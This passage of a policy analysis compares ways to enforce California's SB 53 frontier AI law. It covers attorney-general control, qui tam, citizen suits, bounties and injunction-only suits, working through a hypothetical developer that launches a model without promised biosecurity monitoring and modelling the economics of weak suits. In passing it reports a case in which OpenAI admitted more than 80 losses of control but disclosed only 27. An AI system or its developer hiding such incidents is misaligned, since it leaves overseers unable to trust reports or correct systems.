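Private lawyers can also profit from suits brought by local prosecutors. Under the UCL, the penalties a district attorney wins go to the county for consumer-protection enforcement, but local governments sometimes hire private lawyers for a share of the recovery. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), a public-nuisance case, provided that government lawyers kept control. A frontier act could require prosecutors to use their own staff or pay outside lawyers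 by the hour.

According to Gibson Dunn (2020), the Supreme Court acknowledged in the Abbott case that competing prosecutors could duplicate each other's work, and three justices pointed to ways the legislature could reduce the problem. For frontier AI, the legislature could allow only a few large prosecutors' offices to sue and require them to give the attorney general 30 days' notice first, except in an emergency. The attorney general could join the case or take it over, but would need a judge's approval to drop it. One court should hear all the suits over the same conduct, and the developer should pay only one penalty for each violation. The attorney general could comment on any proposed settlement, and a judge could then approve terms that bind every public enforcer.

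## One alleged violation taken through each design

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a new model in California in March 2027. In its framework, the company promises to monitor conversations for signs of weapons work whenever a model can give expert help with biological weapons. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise in each transparency report the steps they took under their framework. A watchdog reads the new report, finds nothing about monitoring, and suspects that the company launched the model without monitoring in place. Nobody has been hurt, and the evidence is in the company's internal launch minutes and monitoring logs.

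If the watchdog is right, the developer may have committed up to three violations: ignoring its framework, publishing an incomplete transparency report and, if it told the public that monitoring was in place, making a misleading statement. Penalties could total up to $3 million. But under the penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), the amount depends on the violation's severity, so a judge might order far less if no harm followed.

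### With and without an insider

Unlike a private plaintiff, the attorney general can demand documents before suing. This made a large difference in the OpenAI case, where the company admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A watchdog with only a suspicion would therefore do best to take it to the attorney general, if the office is willing to investigate. An application for leave would fail for lack of direct evidence. A citizen suit might survive long enough for the plaintiff to demand the minutes and logs, but an early hearing on the evidence would end it.

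The logs might also disappear. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years whatever it redacts from a published document, but it has no similar rule for internal logs. A legislature could require the developer to preserve its records as soon as the developer learns of a petition or complaint.

Now suppose an engineer at the company gives the would-be plaintiff sworn evidence on release day, day 0. The table shows how soon each design could then produce a binding order to start the monitoring. It assumes the law allows injunctions under every design and that a judge rules on an interim request within 30 days, as the Amsterdam court did over Grok. The dates for the monopoly and the bounty follow the pace of the OpenAI case. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of the attack to 21 July, and Bonta sued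 118 days later.

| Design | Who can start | Evidence needed | Earliest binding order | What can be won | Who can block it | Who sees confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-general monopoly | Attorney general | Enough to justify a subpoena | About day 150 | Penalty; injunction under the UCL | Attorney general | State lawyers, judge |
| Leave to sue | Anyone with leave | Sworn, direct evidence | Day 90, if the office must decide in 60 days | Whatever the state could win | Attorney general, at any stage | State, relator's lawyers, judge |
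| Qui tam suit | Relator who isn't a competitor | Some proof of the breach at an early hearing | Day 90 after a 60-day seal; day 210 after six months | Penalty, relator's share, fees, injunction | Attorney general, by dismissal | State and judge, later the relator's lawyers |
| Enforcement petition | Anyone | Facts suggesting a breach | Day 150, if the state sues on day 120 | Written reasons, or a state suit | Attorney general, if the reasons survive review | State lawyers, reviewing judge |
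| Complaint, then private suit | Anyone | Sworn facts suggesting a breach | Day 90; day 210 if the state investigates | Injunction, fees | Attorney general, by acting or finding no breach | Complainant's lawyers, judge |
| Whistleblower bounty | Attorney general, after a tip | Original information | About day 150 | Penalty, informant's share | Attorney general | State lawyers, judge |
| Injunction-only suit | Any ten residents | Likely breach and likely harm | Day 30 | Injunction, fees | Judge | Plaintiffs' lawyers, judge |
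| Approved organisation | Listed nonprofit | The same | Day 44, after two weeks' notice | Injunction, fees | Judge | Organisation's lawyers, judge |
| Local prosecutor | Listed office | Enough to justify a suit | Day 60, after 30 days' notice | Penalty, injunction | Attorney general, with a judge's approval | Prosecutors, judge |
| Citizen suit | Anyone | A plausible complaint | Day 30 | Injunction, penalty for the state | Judge | Plaintiff's lawyers, judge |

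A private right to damages is missing from the table because nobody has suffered a loss.

These are the earliest dates, and most cases would take longer. The judge might want more evidence, and an appeal could suspend an order to start monitoring. But the engineer's evidence could shorten the wait, since the emergency exception suggested for staged complaints could allow a judge to order the monitoring within the week.

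The faster private suits give the state less control. The three that could produce an order within 44 days are the ones only a judge can stop. They also give lawyers who don't work for the state access to the minutes and logs. In this example, that access is a greater risk to safety than to trade secrets, because the logs would show which requests the company's monitoring misses. A judge could limit access to named lawyers and experts and require them to read the logs on the developer's premises.

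Confidentiality rules can also keep information from state agencies. Under SB 53, developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries about internal use of their models, and only staff with "a specific need to know" may have access to them. The act lets that office forward incident reports to other agencies but has no similar clause for the summaries. The attorney general might therefore never see a summary that mentioned a gap in monitoring.

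### What a weak suit can earn

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains how a plaintiff can make money from a claim that would probably fail. Filing is cheap, but the defendant must then settle, pay lawyers to fight the claim, or lose by default. A plaintiff willing to go to trial can demand up to the defendant's legal costs plus the damages the defendant expects to pay.

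The figures in the rest of this comparison are illustrative. Suppose a plaintiff has a 5 percent chance of winning $20 million in damages. A trial would cost the plaintiff $0.5 million and the developer $5 million, with each side paying its own lawyers.

The expected award is 5 percent of $20 million, or $1 million. After $0.5 million in costs, a trial would leave the plaintiff $0.5 million better off on average. It would cost the developer $6 million, made up of $5 million for its defence and $1 million in expected damages. Both sides would therefore do better with any settlement between $0.5 million and $6 million. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the plaintiff makes one demand, which the developer can only accept or refuse, so the plaintiff gets the full $6 million. If the two sides split the difference, they would settle at $3.25 million, still more than three times the expected award.

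Most of that money comes from the developer's legal costs. The early hearing suggested for qui tam suits would reduce it. If that hearing cost the developer $0.3 million and a baseless claim was sure to fail there, the developer would pay at most $0.3 million to avoid the hearing. A plaintiff might still profit from bringing the claim if preparing for the hearing cost only $0.1 million.

Awards of $20 million are plausible when a statute sets damages per violation. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen 2025) cites the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, under which a consumer can recover up to $1,500 per call or text. At that rate, a class action covering about 13,300 calls or texts would reach $20 million. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under that law in 2024, 67 percent more than in 2023.

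### The same suit without damages

If the plaintiff can win only an injunction and legal costs, the weak case is no longer profitable. The plaintiff spends $0.5 million and has a 5 percent chance of getting it back, so the expected loss is $0.475 million. Even with a 60 percent chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to lose $0.2 million.

The next table compares this with other rules. Under two-way fees, the loser pays both sides' lawyers, $5.5 million in total.

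| What the plaintiff can win | Result at 5 percent | Result at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million, each side pays its own lawyers | +$0.5 million | +$11.5 million |
| $20 million, two-way fees | −$4.225 million | +$9.8 million |
| 30 percent of a $1 million penalty, one-way fees | −$0.46 million | −$0.02 million |
| Injunction, one-way fees | −$0.475 million | −$0.2 million |
| Injunction, one-way fees at double the actual cost | −$0.45 million | +$0.1 million |
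| Injunction, two-way fees | −$5.225 million | −$2.2 million |

One-way fees only repay what the plaintiff has spent, so even a plaintiff certain to win just breaks even. Under the injunction-only rule, whether a case is brought therefore depends directly on whether someone will fund it, and only indirectly on its merit. A foundation might think $0.2 million a reasonable price for testing a serious breach in court, but it would still have to find a lawyer and put up the full $0.5 million.

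Doubling the fee award would separate strong cases from weak ones much better, because the plaintiff would then break even at a 50 percent chance of winning. California judges already have some power to do this. In *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that they may increase a fee award to reflect the risk that the lawyers would lose and go unpaid.

The qui tam row shows why a relator would want a nearly certain case. A relator with a 30 percent share of one maximum penalty needs a 62.5 percent chance of winning to break even. That threshold would fall to about 36 percent if the judge found three violations and ordered the maximum for each, so how the judge counts violations matters almost as much as the evidence.

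Two-way fees are the harshest rule for an injunction-only plaintiff, and they are harsh for most others too. Rosenberg and Shavell calculate that a plaintiff does better under two-way fees only when its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's share of the combined costs. Here the developer spends $5 million of the $5.5 million total, so the plaintiff's chance would have to exceed 91 percent.

In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, even a plaintiff who would never go to trial can extract a settlement, because the defendant has to spend money before the plaintiff gives up. Suppose the injunction would cost the developer $30 million and a full defence would cost $5 million. The developer might pay up to $5 million to settle with a plaintiff whose own lawyers think the case is hopeless.

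Economists disagree about whether such threats work. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, examined a related argument by Lucian Bebchuk that a plaintiff can make a money-losing suit credible by spending on it in stages. They found that the result depends heavily on how the parties are assumed to bargain. If the parties take turns making offers, a threat that would hurt the plaintiff to carry out shouldn't raise the settlement price, and the developer can refuse to pay. A developer with a launch date to protect may settle anyway to avoid the risk of delay. The limits on settlements suggested for injunction-only suits would make the question less important.

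### Delay and publicity

The model also assumes that plaintiffs care only about what a court awards them. A rival developer may care more about delaying its competitor. If an injunction would bring the rival $40 million in extra business, a 5 percent chance of getting one is worth $2 million. After subtracting the expected legal loss of $0.475 million, the rival still expects to come out about $1.5 million ahead. It also benefits from the $5 million that its competitor spends on lawyers. Two-way fees would deter this suit, but not one in which the delay was worth more than about $105 million to the rival.

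A campaign group may value the attention a suit brings. If filing brought it $0.6 million in extra donations, the group would come out ahead by $0.125 million on average, even with a 5 percent chance of winning. It would collect most of those donations in the first week, whatever the judge later decided. But seeking publicity isn't always an abuse, because news coverage of a real gap in a developer's monitoring may do more good than the court order.

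### Which screen catches which abuse

A screen is a rule that stops some suits before they do much damage. Each screen works best against suits brought for a particular motive, but also stops some that should go ahead.

| Abuse | Screen | Cost of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Private grievance presented as the public interest | Leave to sue | The attorney general may refuse a sound claim |
| Suit that duplicates or disrupts a state case | State dismissal | It can protect a favoured developer |
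| Emergency request meant to force an expensive delay | Bond | Employees and nonprofits can't afford it |
| Weak claim filed for a settlement | Two-way fees | A strong injunction case becomes a large financial risk |
| Rival seeking delay | Exclusion of competitors | Rivals often understand the evidence best |
| Suit filed for headlines | Seal | The public doesn't learn of a possible danger |

Leave caught Musk's application, but it would be less useful against a campaign group, which could publish its application and get the headlines anyway.

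The value of letting the state dismiss private suits depends on whether officials can recognise a bad case. Engstrom's *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* argues that agencies are better than courts at judging which kinds of suit a field needs, because they see the whole field. It finds no clear advantage in predicting whether a particular plaintiff can prove a breach. An agency's subpoenas and a court's document demands produce much the same evidence. That suggests letting the attorney general stop suits that duplicate a state case or settle for too little, and leaving a judge to dismiss claims that lack evidence.

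Letting officials give only an opinion on each case may be worse than giving them no role. Engstrom looks at panels some states set up to screen medical malpractice claims. The evidence suggests they encouraged more and longer lawsuits by giving plaintiffs a cheap assessment of their chances.

Even a bond large enough to cover the cost of a delayed launch might not deter a large rival, so bonds should be combined with a ban on suits by competitors. A rival could still pay someone else to sue, so plaintiffs would have to disclose their funding, and a judge would need the power to check it.

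Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed another screen that would let a defendant declare in advance that no court may enforce a settlement. A plaintiff who only wanted a settlement would then give up. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, replies that the rule would stop honest plaintiffs too. Rosenberg and Shavell's own model includes one who might suffer, a plaintiff with a 70 percent chance of winning $300 but $250 in costs. That plaintiff expects to lose money at trial and needs the settlement. Every plaintiff in an ordinary injunction-only suit is in a similar position.

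Restricting settlements could also make developers more or less careful, and it's hard to predict which. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, identifies two opposing effects. The prospect of a settlement makes suing more attractive, so companies face more suits and have more reason to obey the law, but it also makes each suit cost them less. For a frontier act, banning payments to the plaintiff would be safer than banning settlement, because the developer could still end the case by starting the monitoring.

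Legislators who use every screen at once could block most good cases. If each screen wrongly stops 30 percent of good cases, and the errors are independent, only 34 percent get through three screens and about 12 percent get through all six. A statute with all six would be close to an attorney-general monopoly, but would require more hearings.

### Combining a bounty with a duty to decide

A bounty and a petition law together cover some of each other's weaknesses. The bounty brings in evidence, which petitioners often have little of, and the petition law makes the attorney general respond, whereas a bounty alone doesn't make anyone use the evidence.

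The engineer would send her sworn evidence to the attorney general on day 0. The office would then know which minutes to demand, and by day 120 it would have to sue or explain in writing why not. Her share of the penalty might not make up for a damaged career. The confidential material would stay inside the office unless it sued, and a rival would gain little from the procedure.

This would not be unusual in public enforcement. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, a study of more than eighty administrative courts in the United States, found that agencies rarely enforce the law on their own. Private individuals often have a formal role, such as a right to file complaints.

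However, the duty to explain could distort an attorney general's choices. Engstrom warns that making enforcement decisions more visible can push officials towards results that look good, such as a high success rate. An attorney general might sue over the incomplete transparency report, which is easy to win, and ignore the missing monitoring. A judge reviewing the reasons should therefore check that the attorney general has addressed each alleged violation separately.

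The combination still can't produce a case when the office has no lawyers to spare.

### Combining a staged complaint with an injunction-only suit

Under this design, the watchdog files a sworn complaint on day 0. If the attorney general has done nothing by day 60, the watchdog can sue, but only for an order to start the monitoring and for its legal fees. The developer gets two months to fix the problem, and the watchdog has no damages or penalty to bargain with. A judge could issue an interim order by day 90.

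The attorney general's answer would affect the watchdog's chances of winning. Suppose the office writes that it sees a probable breach but lacks staff, and the watchdog raises its estimate from 60 to 80 percent. Its expected loss falls from $0.2 million to $0.1 million. Engstrom found this effect troubling in the malpractice panels, which were supposed to reduce litigation. A staged complaint is meant to let good cases continue when the state can't take them, so a free assessment is useful.

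The watchdog still needs funding, and a rival that wants delay would willingly provide it, so the bar on competitors would also have to cover funders.

The watchdog may also never get the evidence, because SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who hands logs to a nonprofit. If the attorney general declined to sue, the best evidence would stay in the office's files, and the watchdog would have to argue from published documents.

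A legislature could solve this by connecting the two combinations. The engineer would report to the attorney general and remain eligible for a bounty. If the office found a probable breach but declined to sue for lack of staff, it would pass her evidence to an approved organisation, under a judge's secrecy order and without her name where possible, and the organisation could then seek an injunction. If the attorney general took the full 120 days and then passed on the evidence immediately, the earliest injunction would come on about day 150. That is no sooner than under the monopoly at the pace of the OpenAI case, but the injunction would no longer depend on the attorney general having enough staff.

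The drawback of this design is its complexity. The developer could challenge the finding, the transfer and the organisation's approval, and campaign-finance plaintiffs have spent years on similar procedural disputes. The law should let the developer raise those objections only once, in the injunction suit.

### The case for keeping the monopoly and adding staff

A legislature could instead keep the attorney general's monopoly and hire enough specialists to make it work. Twelve lawyers and engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, less than the $5 million one developer in the model spends defending against one weak suit. If six large developers split the bill evenly, each would pay $600,000 a year.

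Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start with press reports, tips or the attorney general's own suspicions, and ARI expects this to catch only fairly egregious cases. Private suits wouldn't fix that, since plaintiffs depend on many of the same leads. A permanent team could review every transparency report as it came out and ask the developer about gaps. In the invented case, the team might have asked within the first week about the missing monitoring.

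Other specialists also want the state to build this capacity. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* recommends that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services work closely together and have access to specialised expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check their claims, and concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. On that view, legislators should give government checking a fair chance to work before handing part of it to private plaintiffs.

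Goldberg and Hansen argue that deciding whether and how much to fine an AI company calls for "prosecutorial judgment, not a for-profit motive". They object mainly to lawyers who would keep the penalties, so their argument is weaker against suits that can seek only an injunction. But even in such a suit, a campaign group could insist on a trial over a two-day software fault that the company had already repaired.

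The first cases will also set precedents that every developer will use. Engstrom notes that companies facing repeated suits can "play for rules" by settling the cases they might lose and fighting the ones likely to produce a favourable ruling. A single enforcement office can wait for a strong first case, but an underfunded watchdog that brings a weak one could leave California with a narrow reading of SB 53 for years.

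A monopoly also does not leave the whole country dependent on one official. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that Pennsylvania had joined the 15-state demand for information about the Hugging Face attack. Once the New York and Illinois duties are in force, three offices will be able to enforce a framework that a company publishes for the whole country. If California's attorney general did nothing about the missing monitoring, New York's could still sue, provided New York's act covered the model.

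This is a strong answer to most complaints about neglect, but a much weaker one when the attorney general doesn't want to enforce the law. *Legislating for Litigation* describes how Congress used private suits as insurance when it doubted that a president would carry out its statutes. From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, the per-capita rate of private statutory suits in federal court rose tenfold. Critics object that this weakened democratic control.

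That objection is weaker against a staged right to sue, which opens only after an elected official has had the chance to act. Additional staff wouldn't provide the same protection, because a new attorney general could move all twelve specialists to other work in a week, while only the legislature could repeal a private right to sue.
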